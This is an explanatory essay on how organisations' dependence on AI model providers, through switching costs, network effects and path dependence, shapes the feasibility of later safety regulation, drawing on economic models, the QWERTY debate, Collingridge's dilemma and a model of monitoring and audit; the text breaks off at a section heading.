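# How lock-in to AI providers affects later safety regulation

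## How buyers become locked in to a supplier

Companies, governments and armed forces now run parts of their work on artificial intelligence models that they did not build. The organisation that develops a model and offers it to others is called a provider, and an organisation that builds its own work or products on the model is called a deployer. A deployer that changes provider has to spend time and money and retest its systems. Economists call it lock-in when such burdens keep buyers with a supplier they would not choose afresh. Lock-in matters for safety because some of a model's dangers are discovered only after people depend on it. Suppose a benefits agency builds its claims handling on one provider's model, and two years later researchers discover that a carefully worded claim form can make the model leak other claimants' records. By then the agency has rewritten its procedures around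 the model, trained its staff on it and switched off the old system. A regulator has to decide what it can still demand of the provider, and how much more it could have demanded before the agency came to depend on the model.

Safety regulation means binding rules that make a provider act to prevent harm. The regulator can make the provider disclose what it knows about the leak, and test the model or let outsiders test it. It can also order a change to the model, restrict how anyone may use it (for example, by barring its use on claimants' records), or order the provider to withdraw it altogether. Disclosure and testing require almost nothing of the agency. After a change, the agency must check its own system again, since a model that no longer leaks may also have become worse at reading handwriting. A restriction takes away part of the service, and withdrawal takes away all of it. So if lock-in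 obstructs regulation, it should obstruct changes, restrictions and withdrawals much more than disclosure and testing.

"Feasible" also has four senses. A demand is legally feasible if a statute or contract gives the regulator the power to make it, and technically feasible if the provider can carry it out and someone can check that it has. It is economically feasible if the people who bear the cost can bear it and preventing the harm is worth that cost. It is politically feasible if officials are willing to issue the order and stand by it when people complain. A demand can easily be feasible in some of these senses but not others. For example, the regulator might have clear power to order a model's withdrawal, and the provider might be able to cut access in an afternoon, but the agency using the model would then miss Friday's payments to half a million people, and no minister would sign the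 order. Lock-in mainly reduces economic and political feasibility, though it can also reduce technical feasibility if no other model can do the job.

### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is anything a deployer must spend or lose to move from one provider to another. For the agency, that means rewriting its instructions to the model, retesting, retraining staff and a few weeks of slower payments. The contract can add other switching costs, such as an exit fee or the loss of a loyalty discount.

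For a single buyer the decision comes down to one comparison. Let d be what the buyer would save each year with the rival, i the interest rate, T the number of years the buyer expects to go on using such a product, and S the switching cost. The buyer stays as long as

d/(1+i) + d/(1+i)² + … + d/(1+i)ᵀ < S

Suppose the agency pays $1 million a year, a rival would do the same work for $800,000, and moving would cost $700,000. If the agency looks three years ahead and interest is 5 percent, the savings are worth about $545,000 today, so it stays. If it looks four years ahead, they are worth about $709,000, so it narrowly gains by leaving.

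Now add the leak. If the agency reckons that a safer model would be worth another $50,000 a year to it, d rises to $250,000, and the three-year total to about $681,000. It still stays. The agency knows that its model is dangerous and that a cheaper, safer one is on sale, and it is not being stupid. (It is counting only its own losses, of course. Claimants whose records leak would do the sum differently, which is the usual reason for having a regulator at all.)

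The same calculation shows what a withdrawal order would cost. The agency will tell the regulator that the order costs $700,000, which is what it would have to pay. But it would also get the cheaper and safer model, worth $681,000 over the three years, so its net loss is about $19,000. A regulator who hears only the first figure will greatly overestimate the cost of the order. However, S depends heavily on time. An agency with a year to move can run the two systems side by side, but one with only a week may have to stop paying claims while it rebuilds. The net figure is therefore most misleading for urgent orders.

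Real buyers seem to behave as if S were large. In a 1993 study of US federal agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s, the economist Shane Greenstein found that an agency was likely to buy its next system from its existing vendor, even after he controlled for other reasons the two might suit each other.

One defence is multi-homing, or using several competing providers at the same time. Suppose the agency sends a tenth of its claims through a second provider's model, at an extra cost of $60,000 a year. Because it would already have written the instructions and trained some staff, the cost of moving the remaining claims might fall to $250,000. At that price, it would leave over the leak without being ordered to. Multi-homing in effect spreads the switching cost over time, but it appeals least to buyers when they are short of money.

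### Low prices first, high prices later

Suppliers can also take switching costs into account. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analyses a market in which two firms sell to the same consumers over two periods, and consumers face a switching cost in the second. In this model, prices start low and then rise because each firm competes in the first period for customers who will be valuable in the second.

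Switching costs can change when a buyer pays without changing the total, as a simple model with one buyer and two periods shows. Two firms can each supply the product at a cost of 100 per period. Switching costs the buyer 30, and neither firm can make a binding promise about its later price. In the second period, the rival cannot sell below 100 without losing money, and the buyer would have to spend another 30 to switch, so the current supplier can charge just under 130. Both firms foresee this in the first period. Because winning the buyer is worth about 30 later, they bid the opening price down to about 70. The buyer therefore pays about 200 over the two periods, the same as if switching were free.

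In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. They accept that it may do no harm, since firms can compete for a customer's whole stream of purchases instead of for each one. But they think the simplest models are misleading. Firms may waste their expected later profits on marketing instead of giving buyers a discount. Buyers purchase too much while the price is low and too little afterwards, and they get the wrong signals about when to switch suppliers. Klemperer's 1987 article adds that buyers who look ahead respond less to a firm's price cuts from the start, because they realise that a firm with a large market share will charge more later.

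Economists have not settled whether switching costs raise prices overall. Farrell and Klemperer think they probably do. In later theoretical work, Rhodes showed that switching costs can raise or lower long-run prices and derived a condition under which they raise them. Rhodes also found that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run.

For safety rules, the average price matters less than the gap of 30, within which a supplier can worsen any of its terms without losing the customer. A provider that could overcharge a locked-in deployer by 30 could instead keep the price the same and let the product become worth 30 less to the deployer, for instance by answering fault reports slowly or cutting back on safety tests.

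A provider could also use the gap to pay for safety. Suppose a regulator, in the second period, imposes a repair costing 20 on the firm that has the customer. The firm cannot pass this cost on, because the rival's offer still caps its price at 130. It earns 10 instead of 30, but it would rather do the repair than lose the customer. However, the firm has already given away 30 to win the customer, expecting to earn it back, so it now loses 20 over both periods. Had it known about the rule from the beginning, it would have opened at 90 and broken even. The firm can afford the repair in both cases, but only the late rule stops it from recovering its investment, so one can expect it to challenge that rule legally.

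Switching costs alone do not usually lead to one firm dominating a market, and self-reinforcing dominance requires another factor. When a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, having more old customers gives it more reason to keep the price high, which leaves more new customers to smaller rivals. Farrell and Klemperer call this a fat-cat effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares. They add that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

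### When other people's choices count

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguished direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect, because each one can reach more people as more households get one. Personal computers have an indirect effect, because more software is written for a computer when more people own the same kind. Microsoft's Windows later became the standard example of an indirect effect. Katz and Shapiro also mentioned foreign cars, which sold slowly at first, in part because buyers knew that few garages could service them.

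An AI model's popularity plausibly helps a benefits agency indirectly, by attracting consultants who know the model, tools that plug into it and job applicants who have used it before. Unlike a telephone, which becomes more useful as more people have one, the model itself does not work better for the agency when a hospital also uses it.

Katz and Shapiro modeled a buyer's willingness to pay as r + v(yᵉ). Here r is what the product would be worth to the buyer if nobody else had it, which varies from buyer to buyer, and v(yᵉ) is the value added by a network that buyers expect to reach size yᵉ. This added value is the same for every buyer and grows with the network's expected size, but at a decreasing rate. Buyers form their expectations, firms then decide how much to sell, and prices follow. Katz and Shapiro accepted an outcome as an equilibrium only if each network turned out to be as large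 as buyers had expected.

That condition allows several equilibria. For example, suppose r is spread evenly across buyers up to a maximum of 12, v(y) is 5√y, and production costs nothing. Under Katz and Shapiro's equations, each firm's price is then 12 plus v of its expected network size, minus the total sales of all firms. In equilibrium, each firm's sales equal its price.

If buyers expect one firm to take the whole market, it sells 16 units at a price of 12 + 20 − 16 = 16. A rival with an expected network of zero could get only 12 + 0 − 16 = −4, so it sells nothing and the expectation comes true. If buyers instead expect two incompatible firms to share the market equally, each sells 9 units at a price of 12 + 15 − 18 = 9, and this expectation also comes true. Costs, products and buyers are the same in both cases. If the two products are compatible, so that all users form one network, each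 firm sells a little over 12 units.

| Outcome | Sales per active firm | Price | Profit per active firm | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm expected to win | 16 | 16 | 256 | 128 |
| Two incompatible firms | 9 | 9 | 81 | 162 |
| Two compatible firms | 12.2 | 12.2 | 150 | 300 |

Compatibility is best for buyers by a wide margin. The two firms that share the market would welcome it because their profits would rise from 81 to 150 each, but the dominant firm's profit would fall from 256 to 150, so it has good reason to refuse. Katz and Shapiro also found in their general analysis that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even where it would make society better off, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

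Chen found that adding switching costs to a market with network effects can cause it to tip, meaning that it moves towards a single firm instead of being shared by several. Chen also found that policies to remove switching costs may make tipping substantially less likely.

Network effects should worry a regulator less than switching costs in one respect. Network effects keep users with a supplier because nobody wants to leave alone. A withdrawal order makes everybody leave at once, which removes that coordination problem, at least if users can agree on where to go next. The order does not reduce switching costs such as retesting and retraining, which each deployer has to pay for separately.

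### Early chance and late effort

In Katz and Shapiro's model, all buyers decide at the same time. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled buyers who arrive one after another, and so could show how a market reaches one equilibrium rather than the other.

Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of adopter, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B. Each new adopter is equally likely to be either type and picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, given how many people have already adopted each. Suppose an adopter's preferred technology is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 7, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its worth. Someone who prefers B will then choose B until A is ahead by more than three adopters. If four people have adopted A and nobody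 has adopted B, A is worth 7 + 4 = 11 to this person and B only 10. From then on, both types choose A, and nobody adopts B again because each choice adds to A's lead.

If ten buyers, five who prefer technology A and five who prefer B, arrive alternately, each technology gets five adopters and either could still win. If the first four buyers all prefer the same technology, whether A or B, all ten adopt it. The same ten buyers can therefore produce three different markets, depending only on the order in which they arrive. When buyers arrive at random, one technology gains the decisive lead of four after sixteen buyers on average, and one time in eight the first four buyers decide the outcome.

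The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adopter, and that B is worth 8 at first but gains 2. The first buyer chooses A, which raises its value to 11 while B stays at 8, so every later buyer chooses A too. Yet if the first three buyers had chosen B, it would have been worth 14, compared with 13 for A after three adopters. The first property listed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, is that the overall result may be inefficient even when every individual choice is perfectly rational.

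Arthur also observed, most relevantly for late regulation, that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the outcome. In the example with two types of buyer, when A leads by four, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to win back a buyer who prefers B. When A leads by fifty, the subsidy must be more than 47. The subsidy needed rises with every sale of A, but A's faults may become known only after many sales. Writers on technology policy call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

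Arthur's result rests on strong assumptions, however. It assumes that the benefit keeps growing with each additional adopter. If the total benefit in the example were capped at 2, it could not outweigh a difference in taste of 3, so people who prefer B would keep buying B whatever the others did, and there would be no lock-in. The result also assumes that each buyer chooses only once. A deployer of an AI model renews its contract every year or so, and by then the provider may have replaced the model. How far the result applies to AI depends on how large the shared benefits of a popular model are and how long they last, which cannot be worked out from the mathematics.

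### The dispute over the keyboard

A process is path-dependent when early events, including accidents, have a lasting effect on its outcome. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A line benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects with, so an early choice spreads. The keyboard layout is the example that made the idea famous and the one economists have argued over most.

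*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) describes how the typewriter industry came to adopt the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters by trial and error until they jammed less often. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873 and largely completed the QWERTY layout. At the beginning of the 1880s there were little more than 5,000 of these typewriters in the United States. Better mechanisms soon made jamming avoidable, and competitors offered other layouts, including the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. By the mid-1890s the industry was nevertheless moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

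David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter became more valuable to an employer if trained typists could use it, and a typing course was more valuable to a typist if many employers had the matching machine. Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY cheaper for everyone else. Because retraining typists was harder than rearranging a machine's keys, which cost little, the main makers of rival machines added QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

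David called QWERTY the wrong standard by comparing it with the keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing on the Dvorak layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the competition among early keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular account of the same work in *Reason*, describes their search for the Navy study. Several academic authors had mentioned the study, but no library seemed to have it. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts.

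The Navy study's evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was weak. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen who took extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 percent. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raises the starting figure and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the adjustment to the starting figure alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Nobody knows how the Navy picked the typists. According to a later investigator they cite, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment.

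That discredits the ten-day figure, which was the best evidence that the market had settled on a bad keyboard. A rigged test tells us little in either direction, so Liebowitz and Margolis have to rely on the other experiments for their stronger claim that the two layouts are equally good. Still, the burden of proof was on David's side, and later work has mostly not met it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, say that David's article entrenched misconceptions about the keyboard in many people's minds. David was more careful than many who repeated the story, and wrote that it did not establish how much of the world works this way.

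Liebowitz and Margolis dispute only one of the claims in the literature on lock-in, that markets get stuck with products worse than an available alternative. They accept that switching is expensive, and point out that moving from Microsoft's older DOS system to the Macintosh meant throwing out a lot of hardware, while moving from DOS to Windows did not.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, count lock-in as a market failure only when people end up with a worse product although a better choice was known and feasible at the time. If buyers choose sensibly on what they know and later learn that something else would have been better, Liebowitz and Margolis regard the outcome as regrettable but not as a market failure. That definition is reasonable for an economist who wants to know whether markets work, but it leaves out the whole problem facing the regulator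 in the benefits case. The agency bought a good model at a fair price and nobody knew about the leak, yet leaving still costs $700,000.

Their other argument, which is stronger, is historical. Personal computers displaced mainframes, DOS displaced an earlier system called CP/M, and Windows displaced DOS, so a big installed base evidently does not protect a product for ever. But a regulator who has just learned of a leak wants users to leave by the end of the month, whereas those users left for something they liked better, when it suited them, and usually when the old equipment was due for replacement anyway.

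## The view that dependence makes later regulation harder

Before the benefits agency adopted its model, a regulator could have steered it towards another at almost no cost, but had no reason to because nobody knew about the leak. By the time the leak was known, leaving cost $700,000. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this kind of problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the argument for expecting late regulation of AI providers to be difficult starts from his work.

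### The Collingridge dilemma

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of cars and the way people used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these harms were plain, cars and their use were hard to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge's summary of that later stage, when "control has become costly and slow".

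Collingridge argued that technologies become harder to control as they come to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many. He also blamed competition, which narrows the options that firms and countries will consider, and experts who have committed themselves to a technology and deflect criticism of it.

The claim that dependence makes later regulation costly and slow does not imply that regulation becomes impossible. Regulators can change an entrenched product even when withdrawing it is not feasible. The United States finished banning lead from road fuel in 1996, about seventy years after oil companies began adding it to American petrol in the 1920s, and did so without abolishing the car.

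The dilemma is also worse in some cases than in others, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues about technological risks in general. It applies mainly to faults that only wide use reveals. If the agency's model misread handwriting, a week of testing before purchase would reveal the fault, and there would be hardly any dilemma. But the leak occurs only when the model processes an oddly worded claim form, and the agency might process a million ordinary forms before one turned up.

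### How institutions grow around a technology

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the spread of electric power between 1880 and 1930, described entrenchment as momentum. In his account, it came at first from manufacturers who had invested in factories for the new equipment. Colleges then began to teach the subject, research institutes worked on its problems, and more and more engineers and skilled workers staked their careers on it. By then many people had reasons to keep the system going that had little to do with whether it was the best one available.

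Hughes thought it took something as large as a war to disrupt such a system. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, note that other historians attribute some of the disruption to social and regulatory movements, when these coincide with technical change. They add that mature systems eventually decline, as French railways, American streetcars and British coal did.

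Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, applied similar ideas to fossil fuels and gave governments a larger role. He uses "carbon lock-in" for a condition in which industrial economies keep burning fossil fuels, despite known harms and apparently affordable alternatives, because their technologies and institutions developed together. In one of his examples, a government builds roads, the roads attract drivers, and the drivers' fuel taxes pay for more roads. In the early years of the American car, the groups lobbying for road building included the Portland Cement Association, the Rubber Association and the National Paving Brick Association.

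Users also resist regulation once they have arranged their lives around a technology. For example, the United States introduced a 55 mph speed limit to save fuel during the oil crises, and repealed it in 1995. Unruh observes that officials who regulate power networks avoid risk and favour existing technology because they could lose their jobs over a blackout.

A government can even become locked in to equipment it bought itself. When Unruh was writing, the US Federal Aviation Administration had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion trying to modernise air traffic control equipment it had installed in the 1950s and 1960s, and it still relied on the old designs. Unruh did not think lock-in was permanent, but argued in a follow-up article that escaping it may take forces from outside the system.

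This evidence supports the view about AI providers less directly than it seems to. Drivers depended on cars and roads, but not on General Motors in particular. Unruh notes that the US government sued General Motors for antitrust violations while continuing to extend the road network. If another provider's model can do the agency's work, the agency's switching cost is almost the only obstacle to an order against its present provider.

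If the regulator instead forbade any AI model to decide a claim without a human check, the rule would disrupt everything that had grown up around AI in benefits offices, including the software firms, the training courses and the budget based on employing fewer clerks. Hughes and Unruh give good reason to expect trouble with rules that broad, but much less reason to expect it when a regulator wants one provider to fix one fault.

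The comparison is also imperfect because power stations and roads last for decades, whereas an AI provider may replace its model within a year or so. Changes to the deployer's own operations last longer. If the agency has dismissed its claims clerks, it cannot go back to processing forms by hand, whichever provider it uses.

### Four ways that dependence could obstruct a rule

A deployer's dependence could hinder a regulator through cost, weaker monitoring, the provider's control of evidence, or the state's own position as a customer. The metaphor of momentum does not explain how this would happen.

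The most obvious reason is that once many deployers have built on a model, a rule for its provider imposes costs on all of them. If 500 organisations each faced the same $700,000 cost as the agency, a withdrawal order would cost them $350 million in total. The figure would probably be higher, because they would all be looking for new suppliers and testers in the same few months.

However, a larger number of deployers does not by itself raise the rule's costs relative to its benefits, because 500 leaking systems also do roughly 500 times as much harm as one. Deeper dependence does, because it makes the order more expensive for each deployer without increasing the harm it prevents. It may also make the rule harder to pass, for a reason Unruh gives in discussing climate policy. The costs fall on a few organised groups who know what they stand to lose, while the benefits are spread across a very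 large number of people who find it much harder to act together. Many of the agency's claimants, for example, will not know that their records are at risk.

Dependence may also discourage deployers from looking for faults. The agency pays to test the model for leaks partly to gain bargaining power. With proof of a leak, it can demand a repair or compensation and threaten to leave if it gets neither. If both sides know that the agency cannot leave, the proof is worth less and the agency has less reason to pay for testing. The regulator then loses one of its best sources of warnings.

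The provider holds much of the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) mentions training data, evaluation methods, records of adversarial testing and the terms on which outsiders get access to the model. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers to document a great deal, but the value of those documents depends on what the provider chooses to include. Lock-in does not cause this, since the provider holds the same records on the first day of the contract. But a buyer loses the leverage to insist on seeing them once it can no longer leave the provider.

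The state is often a customer too. If the agency and the regulator belong to the same government, a withdrawal order stops that government's own payments, and its ministers take the blame. Officials who deal with one company for years may come to see things its way, which political scientists call regulatory capture. But a large public customer also has unusual power to write safety terms into its contracts, so it takes evidence to establish whether governments go easier on suppliers they depend on.

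### A model of monitoring and evidence

Burnat and Davidson, of the University of Bath, built a mathematical model of two of these mechanisms, the deployer's fading interest in monitoring and the provider's control of evidence. The model has two players, a provider and a deployer, and represents the regulator only as a set of fixed rules.

The provider first chooses how open to make its model to inspection, which Burnat and Davidson call auditability, and how much work to put into making it safer, which they call mitigation. The deployer sees both choices. It adopts the model if auditability meets the minimum set by procurement rules, then decides how closely to monitor. If harm occurs and enough evidence comes to light, the provider pays a penalty.

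With the constants that measure sensitivity set to 1, three equations connect these choices:

chance of harm = initial risk − mitigation

chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−auditability − monitoring)

effective recourse = recourse / (1 + switching cost)

Recourse is the share of a deployer's losses that it can recover once there is evidence. Switching cost in this model is a pure number, not a sum of money. A switching cost of 1 halves recourse, and a switching cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

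Economists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the player who moves last, here the deployer. The deployer increases its monitoring until any further increase would cost more than the extra recourse is worth. When lock-in reduces its recourse, it therefore monitors less.

The provider foresees this. It sets auditability at the required minimum, because any further openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. It keeps mitigating risks until further work would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. Mitigation lowers expected penalties because a safer product causes less harm to be penalised for and gives the deployer less reason to monitor closely.

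A higher switching cost weakens recourse, which reduces monitoring. Less monitoring produces less evidence, which lowers the expected penalty, so the provider mitigates less and expected harm rises. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a provider meets the visible requirement but mitigates less than would be best for society.

Burnat and Davidson predict that auditability stays at the minimum however high the switching cost goes, so a regulator who looked only at the provider's paperwork would not notice the product becoming more dangerous. They offer this prediction for others to test.

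### The worked example

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the risk of harm is 0.6 before any mitigation, the minimum auditability is 0.2, and every other constant is 1. Removing all the harm would be worth the cost, because even the last and most expensive unit of mitigation costs less (0.6) than the harm it prevents (1).

When the switching cost is 9, the deployer monitors at a level of about 0.03, so the chance of evidence is 1 − exp(−0.23), or about 0.21. Because the constants are all 1, a provider that cared only about this chance would mitigate by the same amount, 0.21. The provider also wants to discourage closer monitoring, so it mitigates by a further 0.02. This brings mitigation to 0.23 and leaves expected harm at 0.37.

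The table gives Burnat and Davidson's three cases (high lock-in, lower lock-in, and lower lock-in with strong audit) and two more that follow from the same equations. Independent audit means testing by a regulator or third party whose access the provider does not control. In the model, such testing adds directly to the provider's exposure to penalties, whatever the deployer does.

| Case | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
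|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower lock-in | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| No switching cost | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| High lock-in with moderate audit | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Lower lock-in with strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 reduces expected harm by about 27 percent. But eliminating switching costs still leaves expected harm at 0.21, more than a third of the risk with no mitigation. Even a deployer that can switch providers for free finds monitoring costly and has incomplete evidence, so the provider still escapes many penalties.

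Independent audit does much better. An audit strength of about 0.42 is enough to make the provider remove all the harm at every level of lock-in. Lock-in doesn't change this figure because the deployer's recourse matters only while there is some harm left to monitor. When harm reaches zero, the deployer has stopped monitoring, so the provider's incentive comes entirely from the required auditability, which contributes 0.18, and the audit, which has to supply the remaining 0.42.

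In Burnat and Davidson's last case, which they present as a combined reform, the lower switching cost contributes nothing to the result. The audit that accompanies it has a strength of 1, which is more than twice the strength needed.

This counts against the strong form of the view, which holds that lock-in by itself makes later safety rules impossible. Burnat and Davidson call lock-in "an amplifier rather than a necessary primitive", meaning that the problem can arise without it. But if the switching cost grew without limit, the deployer would stop monitoring altogether and expected harm would level off at about 0.42, twice its level with free switching. In this example, the provider's control of the evidence causes about as much harm as lock-in adds at its worst.

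### What the model leaves out

Burnat and Davidson chose the example's numbers for illustration and did not calibrate them to any real market. Nobody knows whether a typical deployer's switching cost is closer to 1 or to 9, or what would count as an audit strength of 0.42. The two reforms are also compared only by their effect on harm, not by their cost. The model covers a single provider and a single round of decisions, so it leaves out competing providers and the effects of reputation. Either could change the result, and Burnat and Davidson point out that repeated dealings might strengthen enforcement or might turn empty compliance into a habit.

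The deployer in the model also can use evidence only to recover its losses from the provider. On learning of the leak, the real agency could also screen incoming forms for suspicious wording, or keep the most sensitive records away from the AI system. These precautions are worth taking whether or not the agency can leave its provider, and an agency that expects to be stuck for years might even monitor more. The model therefore probably overstates how much lock-in weakens monitoring, at least where deployers can protect themselves.

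Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can also become a form of proxy compliance, because auditors and the companies they inspect may share an interest in looking rigorous. In the model, such an audit would have a strength close to zero.

The model's most serious limitation is that it holds the penalty fixed. Dependence might make officials reluctant to act, either because a rule would raise deployers' costs or because the state is itself a customer, and the model leaves this reluctance out. Under its equations, audit has no effect without a penalty. If dependence led the regulator to impose only half the penalty, the audit strength needed to remove all harm would rise from 0.42 to 1.02. Even if every instance of harm were discovered, the provider would stop mitigating at about 0.5, because further mitigation would cost more than the penalties it avoided.

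By the same arithmetic, a penalty about 3.3 times as large would remove all the harm at any level of lock-in without an independent audit, assuming the provider stayed in the market. A defender of the strong view therefore has to show that dependence makes officials unwilling to impose such a penalty, not just that deployers cannot leave their provider.

### Early rules and correctable decisions

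If control becomes harder later, there is a case for regulating at the start, while deployers can still choose freely, but regulators would then have to write rules before they knew how a system would fail. A regulator who had drawn up tests for the benefits model before anyone used it would probably have checked whether it wrongly refused claims, since people could foresee that danger, and the model might have passed every test and still leaked information.

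Early rules can also become entrenched. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes what happened to London's electricity supply after Parliament began regulating it in 1882. Local governments wanted to be able to control or acquire the companies that served them, which would have been difficult if the networks had spread across several districts. The legislation therefore kept the networks within local boundaries, which the engineers' professional body complained were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin".

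Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. Its costs were high and Londoners used little electricity, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into one system and had low costs. Hughes found nothing wrong with British science or engineering that would explain the difference.

These rules were about who should control an industry, and a safety rule would not necessarily do the same kind of damage. London is evidence that regulation can shape an industry for decades. An early rule may therefore last whether it is good or bad, and a bad one may be as hard to remove as the technology. Unruh reports an estimate that formal institutions, such as laws and government agencies, change over decades, far more slowly than AI models do.

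Collingridge argued that because mistakes are inevitable, people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which did not mean that governments should regulate everything early. A mistake in an easily corrected decision is found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to fix. He was suspicious of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

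The advice applies to rules as well as machines. A rule that officials must review after two years is easier to correct than one that stands until a legislature repeals it. The agency could follow the same advice by keeping a second provider in use, or at least some clerks who can still process claims.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objected that nobody can tell at an early stage how much flexibility to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring the air either. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may also turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy proposed, more modestly, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

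The objection is weaker for a deployer than for an inventor. The agency knows what flexibility costs because a second provider will quote a price. In the earlier example, a second provider cost an extra $60,000 a year and cut the cost of leaving by $450,000. On those figures alone, the arrangement is worthwhile if the chance of needing to leave in a given year is above about 13 percent. Croy is right that the agency has to guess at that chance, but this is a much narrower guess than predicting everything that might go wrong with a new technology.

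A much smaller chance would justify spending the $60,000 if the agency also counted the claimants' losses. The claimants have the most at stake in the agency's choice but no part in making it. Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over decisions about it.

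## The view that a few entrenched providers are easier to regulate

If 500 organisations use the same leaking model, the regulator deals with only one provider, and a single repair reaches every organisation. If they were spread across forty small providers, the regulator would first have to find out which models leaked, and some providers might lack the money or staff to fix theirs. People who prefer a few large providers can accept that dependence makes withdrawing a model expensive, but argue that regulators seldom need to do so, and that inspections and repairs are easier when customers have settled on a few rich firms.

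### Fewer firms to watch

Safety commitments are much easier to arrange among a few companies than among sixty. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. But the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, so it is evidence that a few firms can agree, not that they will comply.

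A small group of developers might also regulate itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, includes a proposal for developers to form a mutual insurance company, which they would own as policyholders, and use it to set minimum safety standards. Each developer would then have a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related argument about chips. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Governments can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, whereas restricting access to data or trained models is much harder. The chips also come from only a few companies. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* puts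 Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at between 80 and 95 percent, and notes that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to make the smallest chips. By controlling these firms' sales, a government can see who is building large models and influence who can.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes this reasoning furthest. It proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. The partnership could eventually get priority, or even exclusive, access to the most advanced chips. That might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, which the paper concedes would concentrate power.

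However, regulators could control chips even if no model provider were entrenched, because a few chipmakers could supply dozens of interchangeable providers. Chip controls also work best before a model has been trained. Once the benefits agency relies on a model, refusing new chips to the model's provider will not stop the leak, and taking away the chips that run the model would stop the payments, just as a withdrawal order would.

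### Fewer firms in the race

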